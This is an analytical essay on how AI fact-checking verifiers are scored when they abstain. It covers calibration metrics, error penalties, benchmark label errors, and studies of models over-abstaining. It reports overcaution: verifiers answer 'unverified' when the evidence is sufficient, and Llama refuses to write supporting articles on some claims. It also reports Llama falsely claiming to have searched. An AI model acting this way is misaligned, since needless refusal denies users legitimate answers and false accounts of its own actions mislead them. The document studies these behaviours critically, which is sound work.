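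Yang tested it on 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight fields including medicine, mathematics and common misconceptions. Three comparison systems also used GPT-5.4 but always gave a firm verdict. One had no tools, one reasoned step by step without tools, and one searched the web repeatedly. The counts below are calculated from Yang's published percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Standard accuracy | Selective accuracy | Abstention-friendly accuracy |
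|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| No tools | 92 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The system that reasoned without tools had the same counts as the one with no tools.

Yang puts the most weight on the selective accuracy of 97.8% and describes the abstentions as a safety mechanism for weak evidence. But Evidence Chain Evaluation and the search system each made two errors, and abstaining left Evidence Chain Evaluation with six fewer correct verdicts. Since search was wrong only twice in the whole test, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims that Evidence Chain Evaluation declined. Compared with the model without tools, Evidence Chain Evaluation made one fewer error and gave five fewer correct verdicts.

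Yang acknowledges that search was stronger overall and presents the result as giving up coverage for greater reliability. In this test, though, giving up coverage brought no benefit that search did not already provide.

The source tags also offer some evidence, though weak, that the agent abstained on the right claims. The agent tags each verdict with the kind of source it rests on, and five of the six abstentions carried the tag for web pages, news and forums. However, the agent assigns the tags itself, and most of the other claims carried the same tag, so five out of six may be no more than chance would produce.

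The test is too small and too easy to support strong conclusions either way. GPT-5.4 without tools got 92 of the 95 claims right, so another method could correct at most three errors. Two errors in 95 are consistent with a long-run error rate from about 0.3% to 7%. On harder claims, the same tendency to abstain might have prevented errors.

### Calibration, and what the confidence in an abstention refers to

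Yang also reports three scores that use the stated confidence, and Evidence Chain Evaluation did worse than search on all three. Part of the gap comes from how the scores handle "uncertain".

Expected calibration error compares confidence with results. The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence and, in each bin, takes the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The score is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

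expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b. A score of 0 is perfect, but it need not mean that the verifier knows anything. On AVeriTeC's test set, where 62% of claims are refuted, a verifier that answered "refuted" every time with a confidence of 0.62 would score 0.

Yang counts abstentions as wrong answers in this calculation, at whatever confidence the agent stated. Suppose the agent attached 0.6 to each of its six abstentions and no other claims fell in that bin. The abstentions would then add 6/95 × 0.6, or 0.038, to the expected calibration error. The agent's total was 0.0508, compared with 0.0096 for search. How much of the agent's total came from abstentions depends on the confidence it stated for each one.

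The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a verifier assigns to a claim being true and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A verdict of "confirmed" at 0.9 confidence means a probability of 0.9, and "refuted" at 0.9 means 0.1. Either verdict scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Yang sets the probability for every "uncertain" verdict at 0.5, so an abstention always scores 0.25, regardless of the stated confidence.

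This time the effect of the abstentions is easy to isolate. The agent's Brier score of 0.0385 over 95 claims corresponds to a total of about 3.66, of which six abstentions at 0.25 each contribute 1.5. The other 89 claims average about 0.024, much closer to the 0.0213 for search. This comparison still slightly favors the agent, because the search score includes the six claims that the agent found too hard.

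A penalty of 0.25 for abstaining is also high. If a verifier has a chance r of being right and reports r as its confidence, its expected Brier penalty is r × (1 − r), which is at most 0.25 and reaches that only at r = 0.5. On average, such a verifier therefore does at least as well by giving the more likely verdict as by abstaining, however uncertain it is.

The third score, the area under the risk–coverage curve, measures how well confidence ranks the claims the verifier judged correctly above those it got wrong. The evaluator ranks the claims from most to least confident, works out the error rate on the top claim alone, then on the top two, and so on, and averages the results. A lower area is better. If the verifier gets one of four claims wrong and that claim ranks last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If it ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area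 rises to 0.15. The confidence values affect the area only through the order in which they rank the claims.

Yang keeps abstentions in the ranking at their stated confidence. If they also count as errors there, the smallest area possible with two wrong verdicts and six abstentions is about 0.004. The agent's area was 0.0182, so some of its errors or abstentions must have ranked above many of its correct verdicts. Yang writes that search had the best results on all three scores, but the model without tools had the smallest area, 0.0048, compared with 0.0082 for search.

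It is still unclear what the confidence score attached to an abstention means. On the night of the Elmsby fire, a verifier might return "unverified" with a confidence of 0.95. If that means there is a 95% chance that the evidence can't settle the claim, the answer is excellent. If it means that the likelier of "true" and "false" has a 95% chance of being right, the verifier should probably have given that verdict. Yang's version of expected calibration error uses a third reading, the chance that the answer matches a true-or-false label. "Uncertain" can never match one, so the only perfectly calibrated confidence for an abstention is 0.

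It would be cleaner to ask the verifier for both the probability that the claim is false and the probability that the evidence is enough to decide. The evaluator could score the probability of falsehood on every claim, including those where the verifier abstained. To score the other probability, the evaluator would need a dataset such as FEVER, whose annotators recorded whether the evidence was sufficient.

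### A confidence of zero

Under the rules of RumourEval, the 2017 rumour competition, a confidence score of 0 meant that a rumour was unverifiable, regardless of whether the accompanying label was "true" or "false".

It was not a probability, though. A verifier with no idea whether a rumour is true has an even chance of guessing right, so a calibrated confidence would be 0.5. If Yang's agent had followed the same convention, its abstentions would have added nothing to its expected calibration error, and the same would be true of a verifier that abstained on everything.

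The competition combined accuracy with an error score for confidence. As Derczynski and colleagues describe the rule, the error for a correct answer was the difference between the team's confidence and a reference confidence, and the error for a wrong answer was 1 whatever the team's confidence. They called the overall error, ρ, a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The final score was (1 − ρ) × accuracy.

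Because the penalty for a wrong answer is the same at any confidence, a team that expects a rumour to turn out either true or false should always state a confidence of 1. This improves the score if the verdict is right and adds no penalty if it is wrong. Under a Brier score, by contrast, the penalty for a wrong verdict grows with the stated confidence.

Five teams entered the version of the task in which systems saw only the tweets. Two of them, NileTMRG and IKM, tied on accuracy at 0.536, or 15 of the 28 test rumours. RumourEval's results list confidence errors of 0.672 for NileTMRG and 0.763 for IKM. Because its confidence error is lower, NileTMRG scores higher on the combined formula, at about 0.18 to IKM's 0.13.

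But the published numbers are hard to reproduce. If 13 wrong answers out of 28 each count as an error of 1, the root-mean-square error can't fall below 0.68, yet NileTMRG's was lower. The organisers may have averaged differently or treated unverified rumours separately. In the competition's paper, Derczynski and colleagues call the accuracy "macroaveraged" (averaged label by label), while SemEval's *RumourEval* page calls it "microaveraged" (the share of all rumours labelled correctly). The scores fit the second definition. Derczynski and colleagues also say the baseline, which beat every team with 0.571, always chose the most common label. A score of 0.571 is 16 out of 28, but the test set held 8 true, 12 false and 8 unverified rumours, so choosing one label every time could not have produced that score.

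In *RumourEval 2019*, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) proposed reporting accuracy and confidence error separately for the next edition. Accuracy would suit a system that has to choose an answer, and confidence error would suit one that sorts rumours for people to review. They noted that a system could do better on one measure and worse on the other. They also proposed measuring confidence against a reference of 1. If that applied to every rumour, a team that correctly returned 0 for an unverifiable rumour would receive the largest possible error, so unverifiable rumours need a separate reference.

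### Charging a set price for wrong answers

A simpler scheme does not require the verifier to state its confidence. A right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses L points. If the verifier has a chance r of being right, its expected score for answering is r − (1 − r) × L. This is higher than the 0 points for abstaining only when r is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

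Elmsby's penalties of 1 for an abstention, 10 for a false positive and 4 for a missed falsehood convert directly into test scores. If an abstention scores 0, a correct verdict scores 1, a false positive −9 and a missed falsehood −3. These scores give the same thresholds as before, so the test rewards a verifier for behaving as the platform needs it to.

On Yang's 95 claims, with a penalty of L points for each wrong verdict, Evidence Chain Evaluation scores 87 − 2L and search scores 93 − 2L, so search stays six points ahead whatever the penalty. The model without tools scores 92 − 3L, so Evidence Chain Evaluation overtakes it when L is more than five. This supports abstaining, though these two systems differ by only one wrong verdict.

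### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models do not deduct points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence.

Kalai and colleagues' argument has two parts, the first of which concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and that the rate of false output should be at least roughly twice the rate of misclassification. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are the worst case. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

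The other part explains why later training does not remove the problem. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores 0, and any answer with some chance of being right scores more than 0 on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence. Developers choose methods and models by such scores, so they favour models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Letting a model search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing decisive.

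A fact-checker with two labels gains more from guessing than a model asked for a birthday does. A guessed birthday is right once in 365 times, while the more likely of "true" and "false" is right at least half the time. This argument applies less neatly to FEVER or AVeriTeC, where "not enough information" is sometimes the right answer and earns full marks. Even there, a verifier that has the decisive evidence but can't interpret it scores better by guessing than by answering "not enough information".

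OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table shows the scores above for both models and for a hypothetical model that never answers.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% | 100% |
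| Selective accuracy | 24% | 46% | no value |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 25% | 74% | 100% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

On standard accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a deduction of one point, both models would have scored higher by never answering. GPT-5-thinking-mini still answered too often under this penalty, because it was right on only 46% of the questions it chose to answer and needed 50% to break even.

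Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added an experiment with four newer models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would have rejected it. They propose adding a penalty for errors to existing benchmarks and telling the model what the penalty is.

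People who have replied to the argument mostly accept its arithmetic but question how much it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may answer wrongly because it can't retrieve the fact or because training has taught it not to abstain, and that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. The distinction matters for the remedy because a new scoring rule changes the model's incentive but doesn't add to its knowledge.

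Training can favour confident answers, as benchmarks do. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones, and models learn to supply them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation alongside Kalai's and a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false output on every input. OpenAI argues that such errors are not inevitable because a model can abstain. This is correct, but abstaining exchanges errors for lost coverage, and someone still has to decide how much of each is acceptable.

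Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. Xing expects that users would get frustrated and leave if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, and that measuring uncertainty would raise computing costs. This prediction is about a general chatbot, and a newsroom that is harmed by each mistake it publishes may prefer a tool that declines more often.

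Kalai and colleagues don't claim to know the right penalty. They concede that it should reflect real harm, which differs between uses, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is. This omission is serious for a fact-checker, because a false positive and a missed falsehood hurt different people, and a single penalty L can't represent both harms.

### Errors in the answer key

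Every score so far depends on the test's labels being correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked whether such labels are correct in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the verifier has to say whether the document supports the statement, with no option to abstain.

Four language models first judged the items. When a model disagreed with the official label, three other model-based judges checked its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. If all three approved, the item went to human annotators, who read 344 items at about four minutes each. They concluded that 117 were mislabeled, 159 were ambiguous and the models were wrong on the other 68. The mislabeled and ambiguous items together made up about 16% of the collection.

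In some of the ambiguous items, the document gives only part of a person's name and the statement gives all of it. In others, the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000. A careful verifier might well abstain on some of these. Standard accuracy would count each abstention as an error, while selective accuracy would leave the item out.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and ranked nine verifiers again by macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight however common it is. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 each moved up one place. The other five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top, stayed where they were. MiniCheck's earlier rank had depended partly on agreeing with doubtful labels. On the ambiguous items alone, scored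 by their original labels, it came first with 30.9, while a small Llama model scored 13.5 and o1 scored 9.4.

Some of the change may come from how items were chosen for review. An item reached the annotators only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label, so the corrections were bound to favour models that reason like those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues also warn that the 16% figure doesn't carry over to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels.

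Most of the corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". Before the corrections, a verifier that rightly accepted those statements would have looked biased towards "supported". An evaluator who finds an apparent bias should therefore read some of the disputed items before adjusting the thresholds.

Label errors on this scale are far larger than many of the differences in result tables. In a test of 95 claims, one wrong label changes standard accuracy by one percentage point, while Evidence Chain Evaluation and search differ by about a tenth of a point in selective accuracy.

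### What a results table has to show

Even the three counts hide which way the errors went. Yang does not list the agent's two errors by type, but the published macro-F1 of 0.944 gives them away. For each label, F1 is twice the number of times the verifier used the label correctly, divided by the number of claims that deserved the label plus the number of times the verifier used it. Macro-F1 is the average for "true" and "false". The agent abstained on three true and three false claims. If both of its errors were false positives, macro-F1 is 0.9437. Two missed falsehoods would give 0.9427, and one error of each kind 0.9432. Only two false positives round to 0.944, so the full result must be:

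| | Verdict: true | Verdict: false | Verdict: unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 true claims | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| 38 false claims | 0 | 35 | 3 |

From these six numbers a reader can compute the four accuracy and coverage scores, weight errors and abstentions in any way, and adjust for another base rate. With Elmsby's weights, the agent's errors and abstentions add up to 2 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 26 checks. The same method fails for search, because every possible split of its two errors rounds to 0.978. Its total is between 8 and 20 checks, which is lower than the agent's for any split.

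The base rate of false claims matters more. In Yang's test, 2 of the agent's 37 "false" verdicts were wrong, or about 5%. If only 5% of claims were false and the agent's error rates stayed the same, about 42% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. That estimate is weak because it rests on two errors, but readers couldn't make it at all from the 91.6% accuracy alone.

A table that lets readers recompute every score needs these six counts for each verifier, or nine where the test has claims whose right label is "not enough information". The scores based on confidence need more:

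- the correct label, verdict and stated confidence for every claim, in a file that readers can download
- a definition of what the confidence refers to when the verdict is "unverified"
- the charge for an abstention in each score, and the bins used for expected calibration error
- any labels that the evaluators corrected and any claims that they removed

Results for each claim also let a reader compare two verifiers on the same items. With these results for Yang's test, a reader could look up the six claims that Evidence Chain Evaluation declined and see whether search got four, five or all six right.

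## Verifiers that answer "unverified" when the evidence is sufficient

In the last version of the Elmsby story, the verifier has the fire service's report among its passages and still returns "unverified". A builder who suspects this is common needs to know how accurately the verifier would have judged the claims it declined.

### An "unknown" option on logic puzzles

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models 1,000 logic puzzles, each consisting of some facts and a conclusion to judge. Half came from FLD, which a program generates from formal rules, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The facts proved half the conclusions true and the other half false. The models answered once with only "true" and "false" available, and once with "unknown" or "uncertain" as a third option.

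| Puzzles and model | Right, two options | Right, three options | Wrong, two options | Wrong, three options | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 21.6% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 38.1% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 23.5% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
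| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

On average, the third option lowered standard accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the puzzles. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and treat it as a fault. But wrong answers (calculated by subtraction in the table) also fell, from about 21% to 6%. Selective accuracy rose in every row, for example from 78.4% to 92.0% for DeepSeek on FLD. Per hundred puzzles, the models gave about 20 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

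The option's name and position had little effect on how often models abstained. When Ling and colleagues replaced "unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option within the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an extra option triggers the abstentions, and that models have learned to imitate the appearance of abstaining. The test doesn't quite establish this. The model could still read in the instructions that a conclusion could be undetermined, so it could work out what the odd word stood for, as the model that chose "Cerulean" did. A stricter test would also remove that information from the instructions.

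Their better evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Adding an "unknown" option to four sets of questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set. Difficulty can't explain the contrast with the logic puzzles, because GPT-5.4-nano got only half of one set right without the option and still abstained on just 5.6% of it with the option. But a sensible person would also expect an exam question to have a right answer among its options, while a list of facts often leaves a conclusion open. Fact-checking resembles the logic puzzles in this respect, so a verifier may well behave as the models did on them.

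### How many of the declined puzzles the models could solve

Ling and colleagues then made the models choose "true" or "false" for the puzzles they had declined. About 66% of these answers were right, but a publisher could hardly use verdicts that are wrong one time in three. If an abstention scores zero, forcing an answer at that accuracy is better than abstaining only when the penalty for an error is less than 66/34, or about 1.9, times the value of a right verdict. Elmsby's managers set the penalty at 3 times that value for a missed falsehood and 9 times for a false positive.

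Even 66% is probably too high, because the follow-up prompt told the model to pay more attention and said the question "can be reasoned out", which effectively told it that "unknown" was wrong. The first run, with two options and no such hint, gives a lower estimate. If accuracy fell by 19.8 points because the models abstained on 34.5% of the puzzles, they had been getting about 57% of those puzzles right.

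The results also vary widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and the puzzle set. The lowest figure is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the model did no better than chance and so was right not to answer. That combination produced about a third of all the abstentions in the experiment.

Ling and colleagues estimate how often the models could work out the answer. If a model either works out an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 66% means that it worked out 32% of the answers and guessed the rest. They call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect uncertainty. It is a lower bound only if there is nothing between working out an answer and guessing at random. A model with a 66% chance of being right on each puzzle would score the same without working out any of the answers, and all its abstentions would reflect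 uncertainty.

Other results in the study also suggest that difficulty is part of the cause. On FLD, abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof. The models abstained on 85.1% of a separate group of puzzles that had no answer, so they could partly tell when abstaining was right. When Ling and colleagues repeated the test three times on the declined puzzles, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with 8.2% expected by chance. That rules out random noise but not difficulty, since a hard puzzle would stay hard on each attempt. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the abstention, though, because the rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps.

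It is also somewhat unclear which models the study tested. Ling and colleagues accessed them through a partner company that runs its own copies, and they report that these copies perform very differently from the public versions. They are still investigating why.

### Reasoning traces, layers and training

If the models had worked out the right answer but did not give it, their written reasoning should contain it. Ling and colleagues had a second, smaller model read each reasoning trace and decide whether it pointed to "true", "false" or neither. Across all the puzzles, accuracy dropped by about 20 points when "unknown" was available, but the share of traces from which the smaller model failed to recover the right answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

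Of the traces behind the abstentions, 40.6% pointed to the right answer, 37.4% to the wrong one and the rest to neither. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the first two shares can't be distinguished from an even split. So the traces don't show that the models usually had the right answer and withheld it.

One of their worked examples is a FOLIO puzzle about Jack, who is either a human or a phone. The other facts imply that he is human, so the statement "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4-nano found that nothing forced Jack to be a phone and answered "uncertain". Ling and colleagues read this as a refutation that the model failed to turn into a verdict. But showing that Jack might not be a phone proves only that the statement doesn't follow from the facts. To refute it, the model had to show that Jack can't be a phone, which it didn't do. Its answer was wrong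 but consistent with its reasoning.

Ling and colleagues also looked for where "unknown" becomes the favored answer inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they used a method called the logit lens to convert the state at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. They tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers. Offering "unknown" as an option raised that answer's score sharply only in the last eight layers. At the final layer, the score rose by 11.7 on a logarithmic scale for the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 for the base version and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

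Ling and colleagues infer that late layers override a correct answer formed earlier. But their probe tracked only the word "unknown", and they acknowledge that they never read a "true" or "false" answer from the middle layers. The differences between the three versions of the model are more informative because all three were given the same prompts. This comparison suggests that tuning on example conversations makes a model much more likely to answer "unknown".

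A comparison of four sizes of Gemma 4 supports this for small models. In the two smallest, instruction tuning increased mistaken abstention on FLD by roughly one point for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, accuracy still rose, with almost no increase in mistaken abstention. Ling and colleagues suspect that training examples reward "I don't know" equally whether the question has no answer or the model failed to find one. A small model would fail more often, so it would have more occasions to abstain when an answer exists.

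### Three hundred real claims with the evidence supplied

Logic puzzles leave out most of what makes fact-checking hard, such as loosely worded claims and passages that only partly match them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), by Pavlíček and colleagues, tested verifiers on 300 claims from AVeriTeC: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 labeled "not enough information" and 45 labeled "conflicting evidence". For each claim, every verifier read the same packet, usually eight passages. It contained the evidence human annotators had written up for that claim, plus passages written for other claims and added as distractions. No verifier could search, so a bad search can't explain an abstention.

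The main comparison was between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, an open model. The table also includes models from two other families and two more elaborate procedures built on the 9B model, described below. The counts of right and wrong verdicts were calculated from the published results for each label. They include a few verdicts of "conflicting evidence" and omit a handful of failed runs.

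| Verifier | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Abstentions | Correct labels out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, single judge | 153 | 50 | 93 | 186 |
| Qwen 27B, single judge | 118 | 28 | 151 | 156 |
| Gemma 31B, single judge | 121 | 38 | 139 | 157 |
| Nemotron 30B, single judge | 57 | 22 | 218 | 99 |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 163 | 49 | 88 | 196 |
| Qwen 9B, Tribunal | 130 | 36 | 132 | 164 |

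The small Qwen judge's share of correct labels was ten percentage points higher than the large one's. The large judge was right slightly more often when it decided, at 81% against 75%, but it abstained on half the claims.

Which judge a publisher should prefer depends on how heavily it penalizes wrong verdicts. The 27B judge gave 35 fewer right verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones than the 9B judge. If a right verdict earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the 27B judge scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than 35/22, or about 1.6 points. At a penalty of 3 points, which Elmsby sets for a missed falsehood, the 27B judge scores 118 − 84 = 34 and the 9B judge 153 − 150 = 3. At a penalty of 1 point, the 9B judge wins by 103 to 90. On balance, the 57 additional verdicts that the less cautious 9B judge gave were right 61% of the time, close to the accuracy of Ling's models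 on the puzzles they had declined.

Nearly all the lost verdicts were on true claims. The two judges did about equally well on refuted claims, with 74 and 73 right out of 105, but on supported claims the 9B judge got 72 right and the 27B judge only 44. The large judge answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. Of the two criteria, the one between "unverified" and "true" had moved. The large judge's caution therefore mostly affects people like the Elmsby electrician, who posted something true and wanted it confirmed. If most of the claims were false, the large judge would lose fewer right verdicts than it did here.

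One claim names two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a passage about "the pair" and their eight-month sentences but didn't name them. The 9B judge treated the passage as describing the same event and returned "supported", which matches the annotators' label. The 27B judge and the Gemma judge both returned "not enough information" because nothing in the packet tied the names to the event.

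The large judge was arguably following instructions. The prompt allows "supported" only when the evidence establishes the whole claim, while one contradicted part is enough for "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, and they note that a prompt tuned for the larger model might close the gap. They also ran compressed versions of every model with written reasoning switched off. The experiment therefore shows that a larger model can abstain more under a given prompt, but not how much of this is due to the model itself.

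### Asking five times, or holding a hearing

The vote of five ran the 9B judge on each claim five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority answer, abstaining on ties. It gave ten more right verdicts than the single judge and one fewer wrong one, so it is better however heavily errors are weighted. It also raises the threshold for preferring the 27B judge, which is now the better choice only if an error carries more than about 2.1 times the weight of a right verdict. The gain is modest, though. Changing the order of the passages changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of claims.

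In the "Tribunal", two models, an advocate and a challenger, propose quotations as evidence for or against the claim. A program checks that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor model then reads each quotation, without being told which side it is meant to help, and decides whether it shows the claim to be true, false or neither. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor and the proposer agree, and derives the verdict from the accepted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

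With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal used about as many tokens as the vote and produced 32 fewer correct labels. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time, hardly better than the single judge's 75%, and it abstained on 44% of the claims. It is better than the single judge only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, and better than the vote only if that ratio is above about 2.5.

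Most of the abstentions came from the audit. The proposers put forward 388 findings, and the program accepted 208. Of the rest, the auditor saw neither support nor refutation in 129 and reached the opposite conclusion on 27. It agreed with the proposer on the remaining 24, but a rule in the program blocked them. One such rule requires the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison. In a hearing that used the 27B model throughout, this rule blocked the refutation of a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet gave the share as 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim, but the claim mentioned no year. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on it, although three of the single judges correctly refuted it.

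The choice of auditor largely determined how hearings ended. With the same 9B proposers, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor only 68. Any two versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whatever models filled the other roles. Adding an auditing step therefore in effect adds a second judge with its own tendency to abstain.

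The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. When its verdict replaced the 9B judge's except where the Tribunal abstained, the pair got 195 labels right, one fewer than the vote. But the Tribunal also overturned seven of the judge's correct verdicts.

### When the evidence is taken away

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a verifier that abstains often is better at recognising when evidence is missing. They removed the annotated evidence from all 300 packets, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal gave a verdict on 38 with a 9B auditor and 25 with a 27B one.

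Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the correct label, because a stray passage was sometimes relevant to the claim or the model may have remembered the answer. Others relied on irrelevant evidence. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the 9B Tribunal returned "refuted" based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

Signal detection theory can separate the judges' caution from their ability to tell whether a packet contains the evidence. The signal is a packet with its annotated evidence, and the response is any verdict other than an abstention. The 9B judge gave a verdict on 68% of the full packets and 14% of the stripped ones, for a sensitivity of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.3. The 27B judge gave one on 49% and 7%, for a sensitivity of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.8. These figures are rough because some of the full packets weren't decisive and some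 of the stripped ones were informative. The larger judge was no better at telling the two kinds of packet apart, but it abstained more often on both. On this test, tripling the size of the model had much the same effect as raising the threshold for giving a verdict, and each claim took 2.7 times as long.

Size doesn't always have this effect. In their study of where fact-checking errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues cite a question-answering study by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or erred even with sufficient context, while large ones answered when they should have abstained. In Ling's study, larger instruction-tuned Gemma models also abstained less than smaller ones. A builder can't use a verifier's size to predict its tendency to abstain, and has to measure that tendency on the claims and prompt the verifier will use.

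Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 AVeriTeC claims without giving it any passages. The model wrote three questions about each claim, answered them from its own knowledge, and then judged the claim. It labelled 235 claims (47%) "not enough evidence". A full system built on the same model, with a search for evidence, used that label for only 12 claims.

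The model's answers were sometimes less cautious than its labels. On a claim that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, it reported that "a thorough search" had found no credible source, though it had no means of searching. It called the claim unsubstantiated and possibly false, then chose "not enough evidence". That label was correct under a rule that missing evidence never refutes a claim. A verifier with nothing to read has a good reason to abstain, so the 47% isn't an error rate. Bakke and Heggelund contrast it with an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues, in which ChatGPT 3.5, also working from memory, abstained on only 1% to 8% of claims.

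Bakke and Heggelund also found refusals that had more to do with the topic than the evidence. Their system first has the model write imaginary fact-checking articles, which it uses to search for real ones. Llama refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", when asked for articles supporting them, but on only two when asked for articles refuting them. The final verdicts barely changed. The share of "refuted" was four points lower when the imaginary articles supported the claims.

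### Treating disagreement as lack of evidence

Developers often try to make a system safer by requiring two models to agree before it gives a firm verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested such a rule on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The study paired each of three small language models with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Both models read the same five sentences for each claim, and if they disagreed, the system returned "not enough evidence".

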